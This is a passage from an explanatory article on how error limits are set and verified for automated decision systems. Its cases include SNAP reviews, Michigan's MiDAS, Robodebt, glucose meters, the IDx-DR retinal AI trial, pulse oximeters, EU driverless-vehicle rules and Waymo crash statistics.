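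Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018, but states still do the first round of reviews, and they now have far more to gain from a low error rate. Texas received a $6.2 million bonus soon after hiring its consultant. The Center estimates that the state could owe $725 million under the 2025 law. USDA has tightened its guidance and retrained reviewers, which may be enough, but independent reviewers would remove the temptation to understate errors. The same applies to a company that samples its own AI system's decisions.

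### Michigan and Robodebt

SNAP's quality control has faults, but it gives officials a regular estimate of how often they are wrong. Two automated systems for recovering benefit money show what can happen when nobody sets a limit on wrong accusations or routinely checks a random sample of all accusations.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claimant's records did not match an employer's, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer, the system could rule the claim fraudulent without any human involvement. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds.

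The automatic findings continued until 2015. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93 per cent were wrong. In a wider review of some 40,000 computer-only findings, 85 per cent were wrong. Where staff had taken some part in the decision, 44 per cent were wrong, so human involvement helped but left the error rate far too high to be acceptable. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused.

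Michigan's figures are not directly comparable with SNAP's rate, because they are shares of accusations and SNAP's is a share of money. Reviewing ten randomly chosen fraud findings would have been enough to show that most were false. If 93 per cent of findings are wrong, the chance that at least half of such a sample will be right is about 1 in 3,000. Smaller differences need much larger samples, and even a few hundred reviews are too few to tell whether a state's error rate is 7 or 9 per cent.

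Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a faulty calculation. The welfare agency divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights, then compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other half. Averaging would give A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits. The agency treated the apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

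In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A judge later found that it had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. An error limit would not have made the debts lawful. Counting successful appeals would not have shown how many debts were wrong, because many people paid without contesting them. The agency would have had to check a random sample of debts against payslips it obtained itself.

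## Medical tests and diagnostic software

A home glucose meter can be checked with a second drop of blood and a laboratory analyser, which is easier than finding payslips from years earlier to check a Robodebt demand. Doctors also know roughly what a patient will do with a wrong reading, so a regulator can estimate the harm from the size of the error.

Doing the same is harder for software that diagnoses disease from a photograph. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, has no single accuracy threshold for such software.

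### Home glucose meters

Many people with diabetes use a blood glucose meter to decide how much insulin to inject. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or, rarely, death. Too little leaves it high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years.

*User Performance Evaluation of Four Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* uses a mealtime dosing formula from a diabetes centre in San Francisco to convert misreadings into wrong doses. The model patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate, takes one unit of insulin for every 15 grams, and adds one unit for every 25 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) by which the reading exceeds a target of 100:

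dose = 60/15 + (reading − 100)/25.

If a patient's true glucose level is 200 mg/dL, the right insulin dose is 8 units. A meter that reads 15 per cent high shows 230, and the formula gives 9.2 units. The extra 1.2 units lower the patient's glucose by a further 30 mg/dL, to 70, the usual threshold for low blood glucose, instead of the target of 100. At a true level of 300, the same percentage error lowers it to 55. In this model, the patient ends up below target by the amount the meter overstated, so a percentage limit on meter error allows larger overdoses when glucose is high.

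Two sets of accuracy limits for home blood glucose meters are in wide use. The current version of the international standard, ISO 15197, dates from 2013, and the FDA issued its latest guidance in 2020.

| | Main limit | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 15197 | 95% of readings within 15 mg/dL of the true level below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% from 100 upwards | 99% of readings in the two safest zones of an error grid |
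| FDA guidance | 95% of readings within 15% at every level | 99% of readings within 20% |

FDA considers the ISO standard insufficient, partly because its margin is too wide at low glucose levels. At a true level of 60 mg/dL, the ISO margin of 15 mg/dL allows a reading of 75, which looks normal and could lead someone to skip the sugar they need. FDA's 15 per cent margin allows a reading of at most 69.

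FDA also wants manufacturers to test the meter with the people who will use it. At least 350 people prick their own fingers and take a reading with only the draft instructions, out of sight of other participants. A technician then takes a second sample for a laboratory method. The manufacturer has to submit every result, explain any reading more than 20 per cent off, and explain why such errors would be safe across billions of tests, where an error rate of one per cent would mean ten million bad readings per billion.

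With 350 readings, the outer limit allows up to three to be more than 20 per cent off. A meter whose true rate of such errors is 1 per cent would pass that part of the test only a little over half the time, and one with a true rate of 2 per cent would still pass about one time in twelve.

FDA considered feasibility as well as harm when it set accuracy limits for blood glucose meters. In its guidance, it explains that the limits are meant to prevent dosing errors and that it expects current technology to meet them. The guidance is not binding, and FDA may accept a meter that misses the limits if other features compensate. FDA has also taken manufacturers' objections into account. McCarty (2016), in *FDA relaxes accuracy goals for POC blood glucose monitoring*, reported that FDA substantially eased its proposed limits for meters used by professionals, which some had called unattainable, but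 did not change those for home meters.

Passing the test before sale does not guarantee that a blood glucose meter will be accurate afterwards. The Diabetes Technology Society, a non-profit group, later tested 18 meters on the US market against a similar 15 per cent standard. Only six met it in all three rounds.

### Simulated patients and error grids

The dosing formula covers only one meal. To estimate the effect of an inaccurate meter over time, Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton (2017), in *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy*, simulated patients with type 1 diabetes using 43 commercial meters. Each patient went through the same 30 days of random events with every meter, so that any difference in health came from the meter. *The Financial Impact of Inaccurate Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* reports that the simulation included 100 virtual adults, with 30 repetitions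 for each meter and an error-free meter for comparison, for a total of more than 10,000 simulated patient-years.

A meter's bias, its tendency to read consistently high or low, clearly affected both patients' average glucose and the number of severe episodes of low glucose. Patients whose meters read high had lower average glucose, as one would expect if they took more insulin.

The 15 per cent limit handles bias poorly. A meter that always reads exactly 10 per cent high meets both of FDA's limits on every reading, although its owner takes too much insulin at every meal. A meter with no bias but random errors with a standard deviation of 8 per cent fails, because only about 94 per cent of its readings are within 15 per cent of the true value. The simulation can't show which meter is worse for a real patient, who might notice a consistent bias and adjust for it. One of the three researchers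 also worked for Roche, which sells glucose meters.

A percentage limit counts a harmless misreading and a dangerous one as the same failure. Suppose a patient's true glucose level is 300 mg/dL and the meter shows 250. The reading is outside the 15 per cent limit, but the dosing formula gives 10 units of insulin instead of 12 and the patient ends up at 150, which is a little high. If the true level is 50 and the meter shows 200, the formula gives 8 units to someone who urgently needs sugar.

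Error grids separate these cases by plotting the meter's reading against the true level on a chart divided into zones, from A (no effect on treatment) to E (dangerous treatment). The first misreading above falls in zone A and the second in one of the two worst zones. An error in zone B changes what the patient does but has "little or no effect on clinical outcome" (*Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*). The ISO standard's outer limit requires 99 per cent of readings to fall in zones A and B.

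The zones have changed over time. On the first grid, the Clarke grid, a slight change in a reading could move it from a fairly safe zone to a dangerous one. The Parkes grid of 1994 smoothed these transitions. It also has separate versions for type 1 and type 2 diabetes, because people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors, according to *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*. The FDA helped develop the later Surveillance Error Grid. For that grid, 206 diabetes clinicians and 28 non-clinicians rated the danger of misreadings in four treatment scenarios, according to *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver*.

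These zones are based on clinicians' judgements about the treatments available at the time, and the Parkes grid predates modern fast-acting insulins. The zones are also specific to certain groups of patients. Nobody has made a grid for newborns, so a meter that scores well on the adult grid may not be accurate enough for newborns.

### Testing the laboratories

Laboratories in the United States come under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. For each common test, an approved outside organisation sends a laboratory five samples three times a year. The staff know that these are test samples but not what they contain, and must handle them like patients' samples. For glucose, a result is acceptable if it is within 8 per cent or 6 mg/dL of the target, whichever is larger. The margin was 10 per cent until 2025.

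A laboratory passes a round if at least four of its five results are acceptable. If it fails two of three consecutive rounds, regulators can order retraining or stop it from offering the test. Blood-group typing requires all five results to be acceptable, because a mismatched transfusion can kill.

Five samples can reveal only serious problems. A laboratory that gets one glucose result in five wrong would still pass 74 per cent of rounds. The target value is often the average of the participating laboratories' results, so an error they all share would go unnoticed. Federal drug-testing laboratories face a harder check because some of their test samples are disguised as ordinary specimens.

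The law requires each person who examines cervical smears to be tested individually. Examiners read ten slides, worth ten points each, and need 90 points to pass. An examiner who calls a cancer normal loses the ten points for that slide and five more, so a single such mistake means failing, but one who calls a single healthy slide cancerous can still pass. The penalty for missing a cancer is larger because the cancer may go untreated for years, while a false alarm leads to a further examination.

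### How IDx-DR got its pass marks

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that works without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness but is treatable if doctors find it early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs a specialist.

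*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. After discussions with the FDA, the company, IDx, set goals of 85 per cent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected) and 82.5 per cent for specificity (the share of other patients cleared). The paper explains these figures only briefly, as reflecting regulatory requirements and the number of patients the company expected to enrol.

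FDA explains its reasoning about harm in its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. A missed case delays treatment, but the disease usually progresses slowly and a later screening may catch it. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see once a year anyway. This explains why FDA could accept more false positives than for, say, a test that leads straight to surgery, but not why the goal was 85 per cent rather than 80 or 90.

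The trial took place in 2017 at ten primary care clinics and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, along with scans of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answers, and their grade served as the reference. A separate contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

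IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87.4 per cent) and cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5 per cent). After statistical adjustment, estimated sensitivity was 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 81.8 to 91.2) and estimated specificity was 90.7 per cent (88.3 to 92.7).

Both the sensitivity and specificity estimates beat the goals, but the trial did not show that the true sensitivity was above 85 per cent, because the confidence interval extends well below that. To pass the formal test, IDx only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, which it did comfortably. The guaranteed minimum sensitivity was therefore about ten percentage points lower than the 85 per cent goal. If the true sensitivity is 87 per cent, a trial with a good chance of proving that it exceeds 85 per cent would need about 2,400 patients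 with the disease and some 10,000 participants in all. IDx had planned for 149 patients with the disease.

A standard that compared the software with ophthalmologists would have been much easier to meet. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes detected 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases, as measured by the same grading scale. No ophthalmologists took part in the IDx-DR trial, so this comparison is rough. For a patient who would otherwise have no eye examination, the software only has to be better than nothing, provided that a negative result doesn't discourage them from seeing a specialist.

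The severity of the missed cases matters too. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, so most of its misses were less urgent. But it flagged only 16 of the 19 patients whose thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

The choice of reference answer also made a large difference. A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97 per cent sensitivity in a laboratory study where the experts graded the same photographs as the software. In the clinic, the experts had better images and could see disease that the software's camera missed. The camera of a handheld successor captures even less of the eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that it takes one photograph per eye and covers substantially less of the retina than the experts' wide images.

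### Images the software could not grade

IDx-DR gives no diagnosis if the quality of the photographs is too poor. This happened with 33 of the 852 patients who had an expert grade, and ten of the 33 had the disease. The headline results exclude all 33. The error rates depend on how one counts these cases, as they do with "inconclusive" answers from firearms examiners.

| Treatment of the 33 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
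|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| Counted as "no disease found" | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Counted as referred to a specialist | 88.0% | 86.3% |

If clinics sent these patients home, the sensitivity would fall below the 85 per cent goal. FDA therefore required a warning that clinics should retest or refer anyone without a result, because such a patient may have a serious eye disease. The third row is right only if the clinic follows this instruction and the patient keeps the appointment.

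Another 40 participants had no usable grade from the experts. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, which is also below the goal but still high enough to rule out 75 per cent.

Nearly half of the patients without a full result had clouded lenses or lenses that the experts could not grade, compared with a tenth of the others, and 47 per cent were black, compared with 28 per cent. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of black patients with everyone else gives a gap that would arise by chance less than once in 500 trials. The software's accuracy did not vary significantly by race among the patients it graded, but that finding does not cover those it could not grade.

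The trial also recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases, which raised the base rate of the target disease to 24 per cent. At that rate, 73 per cent of positive results were correct. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the target disease, only about half of positive results would be correct.

### Acceptance criteria for later systems

The regulation FDA created for software like IDx-DR requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, to test under realistic conditions and to publish confidence intervals. It does not include the IDx-DR goals or set any other minimum for these measures.

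Each manufacturer can therefore have different goals. AEYE-DS, a rival system, had to exceed 82 per cent sensitivity and 87 per cent specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. In a study of 531 people, it achieved 93 per cent sensitivity and 91 per cent specificity with two images per eye. Its sensitivity goal was nominally lower than IDx-DR's, but Innolitics indicates that the lower end of the confidence interval had to exceed it, which makes it stricter. The lower end for IDx-DR was 81.8 per cent, so it would have narrowly missed this goal.

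By 2026 the FDA had cleared three autonomous AI systems that screen for diabetic retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturers. IDx paid for its own trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients, and the researchers included staff of the system's manufacturer, AEYE Health.

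In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices, covering risk management, performance monitoring and ways to reduce bias (Periop Leader, 2025). A year later the agency updated its guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The legal definition of a medical device matters because FDA does not test the accuracy of software that falls outside it.

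FDA has not yet settled how to judge generative systems, which write free text. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). AI guidance was also among its priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026).

Sensitivity and specificity suit a system that answers one yes-or-no question, but a generated X-ray report might correctly describe a fracture, miss a small tumour and invent a pneumonia. Someone has to decide whether to count one error or two, and how much worse the missed tumour is than the invented pneumonia. AI-written clinical notes pose the same problem. One approach, based on the error grid, is to have clinicians rate each mistake by what a doctor would probably do because of it.

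European regulators also set no general performance threshold for diagnostic AI. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer specifies the performance its product needs and supplies clinical evidence. An independent certification company checks most such software. The AI Act will require manufacturers to achieve "appropriate" accuracy and state it in the instructions, but this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. The EU does set figures for some laboratory tests. A first-line HIV test must detect all the confirmed positive samples in its trial and give a negative result for at least 99.5 per cent of samples from 5,000 blood donors. This rule is practical because laboratories can store blood whose HIV status they know.

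### After approval

The IDx-DR regulation requires careful testing before sale but no routine publication of error rates afterwards. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, and it accepts contractual liability for the software's performance in place of the clinicians, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. This liability gives the company a financial reason to watch for errors, but it does not show outsiders how many there are.

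Researchers who examined the FDA's records of 950 AI-enabled devices found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was wrong diagnoses or measurements. Recalls give only a partial view of errors because someone has to notice the problem first. A clinic that never sends patients who test negative to a specialist will not learn which of them had the disease.

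An independent test can produce very different results from the manufacturer's. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on their hospital's records. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Hospitals had adopted the program without FDA authorisation, so it had not had to meet even a negotiated minimum standard of accuracy.

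### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Dark skin absorbs more of the light, so the device can read too high and make a patient who is short of oxygen look healthy. The Star Tribune reported that oximeters miss three times as many cases of low oxygen in black patients as in white ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, their readings helped determine who received hospital care.

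Researchers first described the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. It persisted partly because of how regulators measured accuracy. The standard measure, A_rms, combines the differences between the oximeter's readings and a laboratory analysis of arterial blood:

A_rms = √(average of (reading − true value)²).

In 2013 guidance, the FDA asked for pulse oximeters to be tested on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Suppose a device is off by one percentage point, in either direction, for each of eight light-skinned volunteers and reads four points too high for two dark-skinned ones. Its root-mean-square error (A_rms) is √((8 × 1 + 2 × 16)/10), or 2 points, which meets a limit of 3. With the same four-point error, a dark-skinned patient whose true oxygen level is 88 per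 cent would still get a reassuring reading of 92.

Many manufacturers appear not to have followed even that modest recommendation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins searched FDA's public clearance summaries for terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour and found them in 25 per cent of the summaries since 2016, up from 4.1 per cent before the guidance, according to Sleep Review. A manufacturer might have tested a diverse group without mentioning it in the summary, but a doctor choosing a device could not have learned that from the summary.

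The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed stricter tests. Manufacturers would test oximeters on at least 150 healthy adults, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. Researchers would lower the volunteers' oxygen levels under controlled conditions and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements.

A larger and more diverse sample would not be enough by itself. Even if the three groups were equal in size, a device with the same errors as before, one point in the two lighter groups and four points too high in the darkest, would have an overall A_rms of √((1 + 1 + 16)/3), or about 2.4, which is within the limit of 3.

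The FDA would therefore also limit the gap in average error between groups. For any two groups, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 percentage points when the true oxygen level is above 85 per cent, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 per cent. The device in the example, with a gap of four points, would fail. A second test would apply the same limits using skin colour measured by an instrument where the sensor sits, so the result would not depend only on someone matching faces to a colour chart.

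The proposal is stricter than the IDx-DR trial in two ways. The whole confidence interval must fall within each limit, so a device with a true gap of 1.4 points would usually fail. The manufacturer must also include every participant in the analysis, even those with missing or invalid readings.

The test could still miss errors that occur in hospitals. FDA's advisers said in 2022 that weak blood flow also explains some of the difference between patients. Healthy volunteers in a laboratory will rarely have both dark skin and poor circulation, as some of the sickest patients do. The guidance would also leave out oximeters sold for sport or general wellness, which FDA does not review.

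The document was still a non-binding draft in April 2026. Meanwhile, oximeter errors also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics often judge the severity of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night, by counting the interruptions that lower a patient's oxygen reading. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, found that this method identified roughly 20 per cent fewer interruptions in black participants than in white ones (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). A patient with 18 interruptions an hour has moderate apnoea by the usual cut-off of 15. If the oximeter misses a fifth of them, the count falls to about 14 and the diagnosis changes to mild.

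## Automated driving

Fatal car crashes are so rare that a fleet of self-driving cars may cover hundreds of millions of kilometres before it has enough of them to compare. Regulators therefore can't check these cars the way a laboratory checks an HIV test, against thousands of stored blood samples whose status it already knows. Most of them instead ask whether an automated car drives at least as safely as a person, but they disagree about which human driver to use as the standard. The European Union also suggests a numerical safety target.

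### One death in ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers must show that a vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which means no more overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service.

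A footnote to Annex II of the regulation adds a fixed figure to that comparative standard. Based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, it gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for bringing automated vehicles of these types to market. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

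*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the number as merely one example of how to use accident data. Under this guidance, the manufacturer should identify the service that its vehicle resembles (buses for a shuttle, taxis for a robotaxi), estimate the current risk of that service in the same conditions, and derive its own criterion, which could be deaths per kilometre or per trip, or a rate of injuries or collisions. If good data do not exist, the manufacturer can propose expert judgement to the approval authority. The manufacturer therefore proposes its own pass mark, much as the maker of IDx-DR did in its discussions with the FDA.

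The regulation also directs manufacturers to consider, where data are available, how "competently and carefully driven" vehicles perform. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the 10⁻⁷ figure does not reflect this. Accident totals include all drivers, and people involved in fatal crashes are especially unlikely to be typical careful drivers. If, for example, careful drivers accounted for 90 per cent of driving hours but only half of the deaths, their death rate would be 0.5/0.9, or 56 per cent, of the average, and the matching limit would be 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The guidance suggests that a manufacturer could compensate by choosing a stricter threshold, and that tightening it over time may be good practice, but it requires neither.

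### How far a car must drive to prove it

Under the rule of three, it takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 1.2 billion kilometres. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to cover that distance.

Such a test would also fail many good systems. A car twice as safe as the limit has only a 22 per cent chance (e^−1.5) of completing 30 million hours without a death. Even a car ten times as safe as the limit would fail about one time in four.

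American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

| Limit | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
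|---|---|---|
| RAND's figure for US drivers | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, at 20 km/h | 0.80 | 370 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, at 40 km/h | 0.40 | 750 million |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, at 80 km/h | 0.20 | 1.5 billion |

At 40 km/h the European figure is about 2.7 times as strict as RAND's, but the comparison depends heavily on speed because the European limit is per hour. It allows a slow city shuttle four times as many deaths per mile as a vehicle travelling four times as fast. The limit is also easier to meet for a car that spends more time in traffic jams, where it builds up hours at very little risk of killing anyone.

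Few companies could drive these distances before seeking approval, so the European guidance lets them rely partly on simulation. A company lists the dangerous situations its vehicle could meet, simulates many variations of each, and weights the results by how often the situation arises. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 1,000 hours and 1 in 100,000 simulated cut-ins results in a death. Cut-ins then contribute 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the indicative limit.

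A company can also replay its recorded test drives with new software, or calculate how rarely several safeguards would fail at once. If a car's cameras miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and its laser sensors miss one in 1,000, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in ten million, provided the failures are independent. They may not be independent, because fog can make both kinds of sensor fail. Similarly, simulation yields a trustworthy death rate only if the company has thought of the important situations and knows how common they are.

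The EU limits the damage from a wrong safety estimate by letting manufacturers register, for most uses, at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. Manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of any crash in which someone needs medical help, report within a month any safety problem they have to fix, and report on the fleet's performance every year.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* opened the way to unlimited numbers of automated vehicles, but only for automated valet parking. It left Annex II, and so the 10⁻⁷ footnote, unchanged, but added a much simpler rule for parking. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. A limit of zero collisions is plausible at a speed from which a car can stop within a few metres. However, the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user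 that its system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size.

### Which human driver?

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a parallel global technical regulation suited to countries that do not, such as the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety throughout the car's life, credible test methods, a data recorder in each vehicle and continuous monitoring after launch. In effect, each company must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use.

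Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, requiring the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase resembles the legal test for careless driving, which is based on how a driver behaved on one occasion, not on crash rates.

A standard based on a competent driver can be used to judge a single incident. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a child steps into the road. A competent driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop, 13.9 to react and 13.8 to brake. If the child was 35 metres away, an automated car that hits the child has failed the standard, however good its overall record. If the child was 15 metres away, no competent driver could have stopped from that speed, although a careful one might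 have slowed down earlier near a school. Someone still has to choose the reaction time and braking rate, and assuming slower reactions or gentler braking would excuse more crashes.

American federal regulators act mostly after cars are on the road. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it can press for a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. It does not require them to report mileage, which outsiders need to calculate a crash rate. Most operators publish little or no mileage data, so the best evidence on whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers comes from one company that does publish it.

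### Waymo's record

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash severity | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
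|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The rows overlap because a serious crash usually counts in all three. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals here treat the human benchmark as exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the benchmark.

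Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

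The choice of unit could distort the comparison more. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo counts every crash that one of its own cars is in, so the fair comparison is with the American rate of crashed vehicles, about 3.3 per million miles. Using the rate of crashes instead, 1.9 per million miles, would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high as it should relative to that of human drivers.

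The percentages also depend as much on local drivers as on Waymo. Its cars have similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56). But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix. Waymo would therefore meet a limit such as "80 per cent safer than local drivers" in San Francisco but not in Phoenix, even though its crash rate is slightly lower in Phoenix.

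Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. Its total mileage is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes that nobody dies. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be distinguishable from luck. One death in a crash with a Waymo car, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo, since it includes fast rural roads.

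The reduction in serious injuries probably means fewer deaths too, but fatal crashes may have different causes from those that injure. According to Quartz (2026), analysts cautioned that catastrophic crashes are rare and that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's results also combine every version of its software, so years of good driving could mask a dangerous new release for a while.

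### An independent check

The most useful outside test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. Crash reports for automated cars include scrapes that human drivers would never mention. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. For each crash, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

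Only 22 per cent of the incidents passed, or might have passed, this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction is 68 per cent, with a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent because of sampling error on 64 crashes. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

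The results by city were less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that differences in what people report to the police might explain San Francisco's result. Another possible reason is that IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across a whole urban area and did not make the adjustment Waymo makes for the busier districts where its cars spend most of their time.

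Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort similar reports and found that the descriptions often left out relevant facts. Among crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified 47 per cent as too minor to report, nearly always because the description did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues reduced this problem by counting every crash with a deployed airbag, whatever the description said, but they may have missed other reportable crashes.

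### Empty cars and bad drivers

Many of Waymo's cars carry nobody, for example on the way to collect a passenger, and an empty car has no occupant to injure. Jang examined driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved a notable injury, a towed vehicle or a deployed airbag. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes between human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes.

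Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. This is a good answer, because crashes in which airbags deploy are down by 82 per cent, the same as crashes with injuries, so empty seats cannot explain most of the improvement. Jang's figure measures how often a crash hurts someone, but most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes.

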